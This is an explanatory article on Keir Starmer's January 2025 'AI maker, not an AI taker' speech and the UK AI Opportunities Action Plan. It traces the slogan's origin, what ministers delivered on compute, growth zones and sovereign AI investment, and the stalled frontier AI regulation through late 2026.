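# Starmer's "AI maker" speech and the UK's growth-first turn on AI

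## What Starmer said on 13 January 2025, and where the slogan comes from

On 13 January 2025 Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, gave a speech at University College London (UCL) to launch the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a set of 50 recommendations for using artificial intelligence to increase economic growth and improve public services. In the text published on gov.uk as *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Starmer said that Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers" and that its regulation of AI would be "pro-growth and pro-innovation". The best-remembered line was the slogan that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The speech and slogan became shorthand for a shift in British policy towards growth and away from the concern with AI safety that had marked the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

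Labour won the general election of July 2024, and that same month Starmer's new government asked Matt Clifford to write the plan. Starmer said in the speech that he had asked Clifford himself, but Peter Kyle, his technology secretary, said in a written statement that he had commissioned the plan (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025). Clifford was a technology entrepreneur who also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of high-risk research. He was not a Labour insider and had worked with the last Conservative government. When Kyle (2025) presented the plan to the House of Commons, the Conservative spokesman, Alan Mak, thanked Clifford for that earlier work, then complained that the plan was full of "Labour gobbledegook". Kyle replied that it was Clifford's report and that "I did not author it".

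Clifford writes in the first person, and gov.uk files his text as an independent report, but its independence was limited. Kyle supplied a foreword, and Starmer used the speech to appoint Clifford as an adviser in Downing Street, so Clifford helped carry out his own recommendations.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, of the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run these models. According to Clifford, the compute used to train frontier models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before release. The Conservatives founded it, and Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute a month after the speech.

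The Action Plan has three parts. Part one (recommendations 1 to 30), on foundations, covers compute, data, skilled people and regulation. Part two (recommendations 31 to 49) is about getting public services and private firms to use AI. Part three, "Secure our future with homegrown AI", has one recommendation, the fiftieth, which is to create a new government unit, UK Sovereign AI, to win Britain a stake in frontier AI. Clifford used the slogan as a label for this third part, not as a summary of the whole plan.

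### Maker, taker and the word "just"

The slogan as people usually quote it does not appear in the published speech. Starmer called AI "the global race of our lives" and said that some countries would make breakthroughs and export them while others bought and imported them. He asked which Britain would be, "AI maker or AI taker?" He did not answer in those words, but a few lines later he said "We are going to make the breakthroughs", which leaves little doubt that he wanted Britain to be a maker.

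The slogan in its usual form is Clifford's. In his opening pages he lists three things the government must do, and the third is to "Position the UK to be an AI maker, not an AI taker". In part three he changes it slightly, writing that Britain "must be an AI maker, not just an AI taker" and explaining that it needs companies at the frontier to serve as national champions.

The extra "just" lets Britain go on buying foreign AI while it tries to build some of its own. Without that word, a country either makes AI or takes it, and every licence that a British hospital buys from an American firm counts as a small defeat. Only the version with "just" fits the rest of the Action Plan. Clifford wanted Britain to lead "in both building and using AI", told the government to buy from suppliers "from the UK and around the world", and accepted that Britain need not own or operate all the compute it would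 use. Read literally, the shorter slogan would contradict much of part two of his plan. He probably dropped "just" from his opening list because the line is punchier without it.

Ministers mostly kept the word "just". Kyle told the Commons that "we must be makers of this technology, and not just takers". Starmer did not use the slogan himself until five months later. In *Prime Minister's remarks at London Tech Week 2025* (2025) he announced an extra £1 billion for compute and said that it "means we can be an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He applied the phrase to computers, whereas Clifford had applied it to companies. The Law Gazette quoted him accurately. *UK to become 'AI maker not taker', says Sir Keir Starmer* (Carroll, 2025) dropped the "just", and the line usually circulates under Starmer's name in that form. Dating it to his January speech conflates Clifford's sentence with Starmer's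 question.

Two more of the day's documents draw the same contrast in different words. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), calls for Britain to "be a changemaker rather than a change-taker". This is vaguer than Clifford's version, since a country could shape change by using AI well without building any. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) answers the plan's recommendations one by one. Starmer's foreword to it repeats the speech's passage about exporting and importing breakthroughs almost word for word, but has a statement in place of the speech's question: the plan "sets out how Britain will be the former". Starmer therefore did put his name to the strict either-or choice, though without the words "maker" and "taker".

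It is unknown whether Clifford coined the phrase. No use of "AI maker" against "AI taker" is known from before the Action Plan, and when he wrote the plan is also uncertain. Mak told the Commons that it had been ready in September 2024 and due for publication in November. Footnotes in the published version cite web pages accessed on 15 October and 3 December 2024, so work on the text, or at least its references, continued into December.

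This section relies on the gov.uk text of the speech, which seems to be a good record of what Starmer said. It reads like a lightly tidied transcript, with stumbles left in (AI "isn't something sort of, of the future"), and journalists quoted nearly the same words. *A 'restless and relentless' government* (Markson, 2025) quotes him as wanting to "challenge that mindset", where gov.uk has "change". Global Government Forum's *UK prime minister reveals plan for AI to 'turbocharge every single element'* (2025) quotes him as saying his superpower claim is "not some sort of boosterism", where gov.uk has "not boosterism". Transcription errors this small would not turn a slogan he stated into a question.

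Officials are also unlikely to have cut anything from the January 2025 text without marking it. They remove party-political passages from speeches before publishing them, but they mark the places. The gov.uk text of *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026), in which Starmer did not use the slogan, has the note "[Political content redacted]" in several places. The January 2025 text has no such notes.

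Neither of those two reports quotes the maker-or-taker line, nor does Villegas (2025) in *Keir Starmer*, published in the Scottish magazine Holyrood. The fuller press reports therefore don't corroborate the gov.uk text on this line. The Independent's website has video of the speech, titled *Keir Starmer outlines AI plans to boost Britain's growth*, and only a recording could settle the exact wording.

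### The lines Starmer did not speak

The sentence "Today's plan mainlines AI into the veins of this enterprising nation" has a similar history. It comes from an unattributed part of the press release, and appears neither in the release's quotation from Starmer nor in his published speech. Downing Street had sent the release out on the Sunday evening, and Fortune (2025) ran quotations from it before Starmer spoke, which may explain the confusion. Raconteur reported that Starmer "said" the government would mainline AI into the country's veins, and the caption to The Independent's video makes the phrase part of his speech. Murphy's sketch in the same newspaper, *Nice, shiny speech about AI, prime minister… shame about the dodgy wifi*, correctly traced it to "some blurb" that No 10 had handed out.

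However, Murphy misattributed the next phrase when he wrote that the prime minister vowed to get rid of the "blockers" holding back the AI sector. That word, too, comes from the release, whose drafters complained that "for too long we have allowed blockers to control the public discourse". According to the published speech, Starmer said "we are going to remove the blockages that hold you back", and he went straight on to planning permission, grid connections and access to data. He was talking about slow procedures, whereas the "blockers" in the release are people said to have dominated the public debate about AI. The drafters named nobody, but a reader could easily take them to mean those who had been warning about the technology's dangers. The government is responsible for the sentence in its release, but that sentence is weak evidence of what Starmer himself thought about such critics.

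The word "superpower", by contrast, is Starmer's own. The Cyprus Mail (2025) quoted "one of the great AI superpowers" from the speech, and the wording matches gov.uk. In his foreword, Starmer also calls the Action Plan "a plan to make our country an AI superpower".

### Did ministers accept all 50 recommendations?

Starmer promised in the speech "to take forward all the recommendations". The press release also used "take forward" and gave the number of recommendations as 50. Kyle went further in the Commons and spoke of "accepting all 50 recommendations", and by June Starmer was saying "all of them accepted by the government". Journalists, including Markson, repeated the claim.

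The table at the back of the government response gives a slightly different result. Ministers wrote "Agree" against 47 recommendations and "Partially agree" against two, numbers 13 and 21. Against number 24 they gave no verdict at all. Some of the 47 agreements are also to something smaller than Clifford had asked for:

| No. | What Clifford recommended | Verdict | What ministers undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
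| 1 | A long-term plan for AI infrastructure, with a ten-year investment commitment | Agree | A compute strategy and a ten-year "roadmap" |
| 13 | A copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI, for licence worldwide | Partially agree | Talks about what role government might have |
| 21 | Use of the immigration system to attract graduates of top AI universities | Partially agree | A later statement in the Industrial Strategy, and a reminder of existing visas |
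| 24 | Reform of the copyright rules on text and data mining, to be at least as competitive as the EU's | None | "The government has launched a consultation" |
| 28 | A duty on all regulators to report yearly on how they have enabled AI innovation | Agree | A request to regulators with significant AI activity |
| 42 | Mandatory interoperability, reusable code and open sourcing in government systems | Agree | The same "whenever appropriate" |

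In number 21, Clifford complained that the High Potential Individual visa, open to graduates of certain foreign universities, left out places such as the Indian Institutes of Technology. Ministers answered that those graduates could apply for other visas. In his speech the same day, Starmer cited the same scheme, "the high potential visa routes", as proof that Britain welcomed talent.

The problem with number 24 is more serious. It concerns text and data mining, the copying of large amounts of material for computer analysis. Developers train AI models this way, and the rules on it decide when they may use copyrighted work. The government's consultation on changing those rules was open until 25 February. Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, told Kyle that a plan promising reform made "a nonsense of that consultation". He answered that ministers were open-minded and listening, which is hard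 to reconcile with his statement a few minutes earlier. Either he had accepted number 24 and the consultation was for show, or the consultation was genuine and he had accepted at most 49. The table supports the second reading. Starmer's speech used the verb "take forward", which can cover holding a consultation in a way that "accept" cannot.

So "all 50" overstates the case, but not by much, and the plan was clearly government policy from that day on. The response to recommendation 50, which the slogan belongs to, is more revealing. Clifford listed what UK Sovereign AI should offer to frontier companies, starting with direct investment. Ministers wrote "Agree" and named four kinds of help: the use of AI Growth Zones (areas with faster planning approval and better access to power for data centres), possible access to data, support in moving talented people to Britain, and introductions to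 the national security community. They did not mention investment. Their list begins with the word "including", so they had not ruled it out, but on 13 January the government had agreed to make Britain an AI maker without committing to invest in the companies that would build the AI.

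## What being an "AI maker" was supposed to mean

Clifford defined an AI maker in two ways, and the second is much harder to satisfy. The opening pages of the UK government's Action Plan ask for "true national champions at critical layers of the AI stack". A national champion is a domestic company that a government backs to lead an industry. The stack is everything AI depends on, from chips and data centres to models and the products that use them. Part three requires the champions to be companies "at the frontier". A successful British chip designer would meet the first definition, but only a company that can compete with OpenAI or Anthropic would meet the second.

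In both, the purpose is for Britain to make money from AI and to have influence over the "values, safety and governance" of future systems. Clifford expected the people who decide how these systems operate, including how safe they are, to have "huge influence over our lives", and he did not want all of them to be abroad.

A country could be called an AI "maker" for owning the companies that build frontier models, hosting the data centres that run them, doing the research behind them, or building products on foreign companies' models. Clifford wanted Britain to do all four, but they bring different benefits. A data centre brings construction work and some permanent jobs, though its owner decides who may use it. Research attracts skilled people and occasionally produces a company. Products built on other people's models may well bring the most growth, but the supplier can raise the price or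 withdraw the model. Jonathan Reynolds, Burnham's business secretary, has warned about losing access to foreign models. Only ownership gives the final say over how a frontier model behaves. Clifford's slogan was about ownership, but most of the money ministers have announced since is for hosting.

### The asymmetric bet

Clifford called Britain's decision to seek a stake in advanced AI an asymmetric bet, meaning one whose possible gain is much larger than its possible loss. His argument has four premises: AI progress will probably continue; investing too little would be worse than investing too much; a stake in the technology brings influence over it; and the state can help create companies worth having a stake in.

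He based the first premise on his own judgement that "experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue". *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, an essay about the plan on the American law and security website Just Security, cites "ample and credible warning that AI may soon plateau". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI may transform the economy as electricity and the internet did, but they reject the picture of it as a potentially superintelligent entity. If they are right, Britain may not need to own frontier AI, just as a country could grow rich using electricity without having invented the dynamo.

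Clifford replies to the sceptics that even if progress slows, Britain will gain from using today's models and from better infrastructure and skills. This is a good defence of the first two parts of his plan, but a weaker one of the third, because a slowdown would make a frontier champion less valuable. Progress has been rapid since the plan, and had not plateaued by December 2026. That supports Clifford against Just Security, but it does not settle whether a country has to own frontier companies to benefit from them.

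The second premise is that the risks of underinvesting "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". Just Security directed its main criticism at this premise, arguing that the plan meant "prioritizing a speculative benefit in the future over safeguarding against foreseeable risks". It cited data centres' energy and water use, the privacy of sensitive data, and who answers for AI when it goes wrong. The essay traces this attitude to venture capital. A venture investor can lose only the money invested, but a government that rolls out a harmful system also imposes losses on people who never agreed to the risk, and Clifford's comparison leaves those people out.

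He did deal with such harms elsewhere. He wrote that government must protect citizens from the most significant risks, asked ministers to reduce the environmental and security risks of data centres (recommendation 5), and argued that good regulation speeds up adoption by making people trust AI. Just Security acknowledged the passages on regulation but found them short on detail. On data centres, later evidence supports the critics. *Zoned Out*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, found that ministers had still not published national environmental or social impact assessments for the AI Growth Zones, and that the government's Sustainability Working Group had met once in 17 months. Spotlight on Corruption is not neutral, since it wants a moratorium on new data centres, but ministers could easily rebut these findings if they were wrong.

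The third premise, that a stake brings influence, is the weakest. Clifford called AISI "a significant and growing source of international influence", though it owns no part of any AI company. A small shareholding rarely lets an investor decide anything. Clifford's answer was that UK Sovereign AI would offer companies money, sites, data and help with recruitment, and "in exchange" secure some influence over how they govern frontier AI. He did not say whether that meant a board seat, a veto over a sale to foreigners, or conditions on safety.

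Clifford thought the existing frontier companies were so far ahead that the market alone would not fund a challenger. He wanted the state to create champions through "something more akin to Japan's MITI or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s". MITI was the ministry that steered Japanese industry after the war, and economists still argue over how much it contributed to the country's success. Singapore's board is an odd model for creating champions, since it made its name by persuading foreign multinationals to build factories there, which is hosting rather than making. Clifford admitted that the task was difficult. He answered the usual complaint that governments pick losers by saying the new unit should make "concentrated bets" in a few areas, accept that some would fail, and use assets that only a state has.

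He never estimated the chance of success. Even with a huge potential gain and a modest cost, an investment is a bad one if it is too small to have a real chance of succeeding, so much depends on the size of the measures he proposed.

### The instruments, and a sum from the footnotes

Clifford proposed three main instruments. UK Sovereign AI would invest in companies, form joint ventures and start new firms. AI Growth Zones would attract private data centres, especially to former industrial areas. The third was an expansion of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, whose capacity Clifford wanted to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected public machines to remain the smallest part of the compute Britain uses.

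Two of Clifford's footnotes make it possible to check what a twentyfold increase would achieve. In the first, he assumes that compute requirements grow fourfold a year. In the second, he assumes that by 2030 a pound will buy eight times as much computing, and that the same computing will need a quarter of the power. He does not do the following calculations himself.

If computing requirements grow fourfold a year, they grow 1,024-fold in five years. If public capacity grows 20-fold in that time, the share of requirements it covers falls to about a fiftieth of its starting level. Requirements would grow 20-fold in roughly 26 months. If a pound buys eight times as much computing in 2030 and the government buys everything at 2030 prices, 20 times the capacity would cost 2.5 times as much as the original machines, and keeping up with requirements in full would cost 128 times as much. The 20-fold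 expansion would use about five times as much electricity as the original machines.

Clifford described the twentyfold expansion as having to "run to stand still", but on his own assumptions Britain would still fall behind. In part three he uses an even faster rate, expecting frontier training compute to come close to repeating its 10,000-fold growth by 2029. At that rate, about 6.3-fold a year, frontier training compute would grow twentyfold in less than 20 months.

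Clifford's stated aim was to let researchers train "multiple AI models a year". A twentyfold increase in compute is a sensible target for that, because a university laboratory does not need to match the world's largest training runs. The increase would not give a British company enough compute to catch up with frontier developers.

### What the government promised, started and finished

In a January 2026 progress update, the UK government claimed to have met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions, though some of those commitments were smaller than the actions themselves. It listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the work still to do.

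The clearest finished project is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that ministers launched in July 2025. Little of the credit belongs to the plan, because the UK government had already said in January 2025 that researchers would soon start using the machine. Other machines had been promised but not delivered at the time of the update. Ministers said they would pay for a sixfold increase in capacity at Cambridge by spring 2026, and they had committed £2 billion to the whole twentyfold expansion.

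Starmer's government cancelled a planned £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh in August 2024, saying that the Conservatives had never funded it. Clifford left general scientific computing out of his review but urged ministers to settle the matter quickly, and in June 2025 they revived the project with £750 million. In January 2026 it was still being called "the next national supercomputer", while funding for Edinburgh's older machine, Archer2, had been extended only to November 2026.

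Ministers had designated five growth zones by January 2026, including two in Wales and one in Scotland, and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Much of that money may not exist. Ministers had said the North East zone would attract up to £20 billion. Spotlight on Corruption traced that figure through a freedom of information request, and *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that it was officials' estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the designation, and developers planned no more. EuropeanPowell is a pseudonymous blogger who advised on the Spotlight report, so the two sources are not independent.

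The other large figure is £8.2 billion for the zone in Lanarkshire. Added to the North East's £20 billion, it makes exactly £28.2 billion, the official total for all five zones. Ministers gave no breakdown, and the match may be a coincidence. If it is not, the total includes nothing for the other three zones, and about 70 per cent of it is the North East figure, which is an estimate of money needed.

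Work in Lanarkshire has at least started. In August 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced an expansion there. But Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports that a Guardian investigation found the project had misrepresented its plans for a nuclear reactor's worth of power.

The best independent count of working data centres comes from *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on trade directories and company websites because the government does not publish its own count. At the end of October 2026, it found 154 sites with a combined capacity of about 2.1 gigawatts (GW). Of these, 93 were under 10 megawatts (MW), and only one, a campus near Cardiff owned by the American operator Vantage, exceeded 100 MW. Culham in Oxfordshire, which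 ministers named in January 2025 as the first growth zone, was supposed to begin at 100 MW and rise to 500 MW, but it is not yet among the largest sites.

Established operators plan another 5.3 GW, nearly three-quarters of it in sites above 100 MW. Burnham's government wants this construction to go ahead. His growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure" in November (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). A draft policy would let ministers decide on the largest sites, with a presumption in favour of consent.

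The launch-day press release also advertised £14 billion from three companies. Vantage accounted for about £12 billion. Kyndryl, an American IT services firm, promised jobs in Liverpool. Nscale, a British company, pledged $2.5 billion over three years and said it had signed a contract to build the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre at Loughton in Essex by 2026. The Guardian later found a scaffolding yard on the site, as the trade publication Capacity reported. In October 2026, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the grid could not supply enough power. Nscale will miss its completion date by years. *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* (DCD) reported that Microsoft, the intended main tenant, then withdrew. *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) noted that Microsoft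 was the only customer Nscale had publicly announced. The Vantage money is harder to trace because the company was already running its Cardiff campus before the plan.

UK Sovereign AI has done better than its start suggested. Ministers left direct investment out of their first response to Clifford, then gave the unit up to £500 million and planned its main investing phase for April 2026. By September it had backed eleven companies, according to The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026). Its largest publicly known deal came in November, when it joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer based in London and Bristol. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) values Fractile at over £5 billion. Later that month, the unit and a national security fund joined a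 $70 million round for Agon, a defence AI start-up. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the state did not disclose its share.

These are real investments in British companies, but they are small compared with Clifford's ambition. The UK Sovereign AI Fund advertises investments of about £1 million to £10 million, and £10 million buys at most 0.2 per cent of a company worth £5 billion. The fund also offers start-ups up to a million hours on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, which equals about 114 chips running for a year. Fractile and Agon do not build frontier models. In the January 2026 update, ministers went back to the easier of Clifford's two definitions, describing the unit's aim as helping companies lead in "critical parts of the AI value chain".

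Funding for the wider policy has grown. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* covers a later programme worth £1.1 billion. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a September 2026 open letter in which technology executives asked for £20 billion. The executives have an obvious interest in a high figure, but the gap gives some idea of how far public spending is from what the industry thinks is needed.

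### DeepMind and foreign data centres

Clifford lists DeepMind among "local AI winners", although Google has owned it since 2014. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, its researchers there help develop Google's frontier models, and many British AI careers have begun there. Judged by research, Britain was already an AI maker when Starmer gave his speech. But it didn't own what it made, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes DeepMind's profits and decides what it releases. If DeepMind still counts as a national champion, Britain hardly needed a new unit to create one, and if it doesn't, a plan to create champions has to include some way of keeping them British-owned. CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, is one of the other investors in Fractile.

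Foreign-owned data centres are a clearer case, because Clifford dealt with them openly. He divided compute into "sovereign" (which the public sector owns or allocates), "domestic" (privately owned but in Britain) and "international". By these definitions, an American company's data centre in Scotland is domestic. It comes under British law and brings spending to the area, and Clifford thought it would improve economic security, but it doesn't give Britain ownership of any AI. Alexander found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large American firms dominate the construction pipeline, and that the only announced tenant in Lanarkshire is CoreWeave, also American. Hosting many such sites makes a country an AI maker only in a loose sense, and calling them "sovereign", as some ministers do, is even less accurate.

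### Narayan's remark and the missing copyright reform

At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, suggested that Britain could not build a frontier model. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres "to build superintelligence" and that its copyright position made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual kind. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. One that copies other material without permission risks a civil lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thinks the real obstacle is that rights to the large amounts of text needed are difficult and expensive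 to get.

British courts have not settled the question either. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing told Breese that the closest test was Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The case also shows why the law discourages training models in Britain more than using them there, since a company can do the copying in another country.

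Narayan's point about infrastructure was better supported, given how few large data centres Alexander found. But he gave these obstacles as a reason not to rush into new legislation, whereas Clifford had wanted to remove both. British law lets researchers copy works for computer analysis only for non-commercial purposes. EU law also allows commercial copying unless the rights holder opts out. Clifford wrote that the uncertainty had "gone on too long", and recommendation 24 used the EU as its benchmark.

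The copyright dispute has gone on longer. Ministers consulted on an exception close to the EU's, and musicians, writers and publishers campaigned hard against it. By October 2026, the lawyers Breese interviewed were still describing a system with no such exception for commercial AI training. The January 2026 progress update does not discuss changing the rules. The closest it comes is the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where museums and archives can license digitised collections, which was then being piloted with 12 institutions. Ministers seem to have found it easier to help developers buy material than to let them copy it for free, and that suits Google better than it suits a British start-up.

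## "Pro-innovation" regulation and the promised law on frontier AI

Only a few lines of the speech concern regulation. Starmer said that Britain was "now in control of our regulatory regime" and would "go our own way on this". He said it would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", so that the eventual rules would be proportionate and "grounded in the science".

The published speech names neither the European nor the American approach, though many people remember this as a rejection of both. Starmer mentioned only "different approaches around the world", though "now in control" is presumably a reference to Brexit. He made the contrast explicit in a Financial Times article the same day, saying that Britain need not follow the path of either the US or the EU. Clifford was less determined to be different, since his recommendation 24 took the EU's copyright rules as the standard to match.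 Sunak's government had already used the "pro-innovation" label in the title of its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

Starmer left room for binding rules. He talked about "when we do it", and on the same day his ministers promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models. They never introduced such a law while he was in office.

### Sector regulators and the EU's single law

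Britain has no general AI statute. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan answers to the financial regulators, and an employer that uses it to sift job applications must obey equality and data protection law. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists competition, product safety and online safety among the other areas of law that already apply. The attraction is that these regulators know their industries and can act against a harmful product before anyone agrees on a legal definition of AI.

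The approach works less well for the companies that build the models, because most of these laws apply to whoever uses a model for a particular purpose. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives the fullest criticism. After an inquiry of more than a year, this committee of MPs and peers called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates the regulators. It also found that large developers are too free to pass liability on to their customers, who are often less able to spot faults. The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. These proposals go well beyond anything Labour had promised, since they would also cover everyday uses such as facial recognition and the monitoring of workers.

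The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a single law for the whole economy. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. It also puts duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how their customers use them. The European Commission alone enforces these duties. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI has none of these powers and tests a model only if the developer agrees.

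The EU AI Act can still miss the incidents that people most want it to catch. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits AI systems in use better than the frontier models behind them, so a developer might not have to report an incident that did no physical damage. The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches. Starmer could fairly take this as support for understanding the technology before regulating it, although Britain, unlike the EU, has no such law to amend.

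### Regulators as promoters of AI

Recommendation 28 would require every regulator to publish a yearly account of how it had enabled AI innovation in its sector. Clifford suspected this might not be enough. He suggested that if regulators still lacked the incentive to promote AI, ministers should consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk, which could license trials of AI products even where a sector's rules would otherwise prevent them.

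The obvious objection is that this puts innovation above protection, because a regulator that has to publish a list of the products it helped, but not the harms it prevented, has a reason to favour approval. In Clifford's defence, regulators already have protective duties in law, and the public blames them far more often for allowing a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one. A yearly report might correct the resulting bias towards caution. This is a reasonable argument for the report but a poor one for the central body, which would let officials whose job is to promote AI decide when patients or bank customers could do without the usual safeguards.

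Ministers settled for requesting reports from the regulators most involved with AI. In reply to recommendation 26, they also promised that departments would stress "safe AI innovation" in their guidance to regulators, where this was an issue and the law allowed it. Clifford had also warned that some regulators urgently needed more AI expertise. This shortage may matter more than either reform, because a sector-based system depends on the quality of its regulators. In response, the UK government promised to assess their needs before the 2025 Spending Review.

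### The frontier AI bill, 2024 to 2026

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws. This commitment was vaguer, because ministers said only that they would seek to establish appropriate legislation and listed no AI bill.

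The government was more definite on 13 January 2025. Recommendation 23, as the government summarised it, was only to keep supporting and expanding AISI. The government agreed and added two promises. The technology department would consult on a law to give businesses "regulatory certainty" and protect the country from "the critical risks associated with the next generation" of the most powerful models. The government also intended to make AISI a statutory body, meaning one set up by Act of Parliament, which a later minister could not simply close. It gave spring 2025 as the date for both. These promises were in a table at the back of the government response, and most accounts of the day missed them.

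Spring 2025 passed without a consultation. The Guardian had reported in February that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June it reported a further delay of at least a year. By then Kyle wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright. This tied a fairly narrow safety measure, which would affect a handful of companies, to the most bitter argument in British AI policy.

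Officials also worked on requiring developers to have their models tested before release. According to a Guardian report of 18 September 2026, that work lapsed in Starmer's last months in office. By October the technology department, which had promised the consultation, no longer existed. Science and innovation had moved to the business department, now under Reynolds, while Narayan, the AI minister, was making statements from the Cabinet Office.

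Parliament did pass one relevant law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough found in October that ministers had not used the power, and that the government had still introduced no legislation on the most powerful models, more than two years after the manifesto.

The government's official position had begun to change by then. In September a spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". Breese found the government divided over how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

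### An amendment to the cyber bill

The nearest thing to a frontier AI law was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as energy, health and drinking water from attack. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for instance through near-miss reporting. The government tabled the amendment, a new clause, a week later.

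Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much wider powers, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. She explains that if an energy company or a data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Smith opposes the clause, and her reading may be the broadest one possible. Telecompaper reports that a consultation and secondary legislation will follow, so developers will not know their actual duties until then.

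Labour had promised a frontier AI bill that would regulate a few companies because their models were powerful. On Smith's reading, the clause would instead regulate a developer because of who uses its model. It could therefore cover a modest open model in a power station's software but leave out a far more capable one that no essential service had bought.

Smith also complained that the government had tabled the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving a single day for proper scrutiny. The Commons did consider the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), but such debates are usually short. Her complaint is fair, because after two years of promising to consult on a law for AI developers, ministers proposed powers over them before holding the consultation.

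### The ten gaps

The Commons committee that oversees Reynolds's department began hearings on AI safety on 13 October. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from the companies, and finally from AISI and government officials. When it announced the inquiry, it said it would assess the protections proposed in the cyber bill.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The MPs had agreed the text only four weeks after that first hearing, though they also drew on evidence from April. The committee has a Labour chair, Liam Byrne, and a Labour majority, so this was not an opposition attack.

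They found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. AISI has no legal right to examine a model, and no one independent has to check developers' safety claims. Developers face too few controls on how they train models, contain them and use them internally before release. They do not have to produce evidence of safety before a launch or report incidents afterwards, and the government has no power to restrict or stop a model's deployment. There are too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The last two gaps are weak routes to compensation and poor protection for whistleblowers.

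The committee did not think one law would fill all ten gaps, so it proposed combining five approaches: targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

The report made its case in terms of growth, as its title suggests. The MPs argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. Clifford had said much the same about regulation and adoption. The committee cited estimates, based on work by the OECD, that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, though the low end of the range would be nearer £12 billion. These estimates do not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

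### Reynolds's case against a law

In a BBC appearance on 6 December, Reynolds rejected a new AI law. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his main worry was that Britain might take a legal step "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away".

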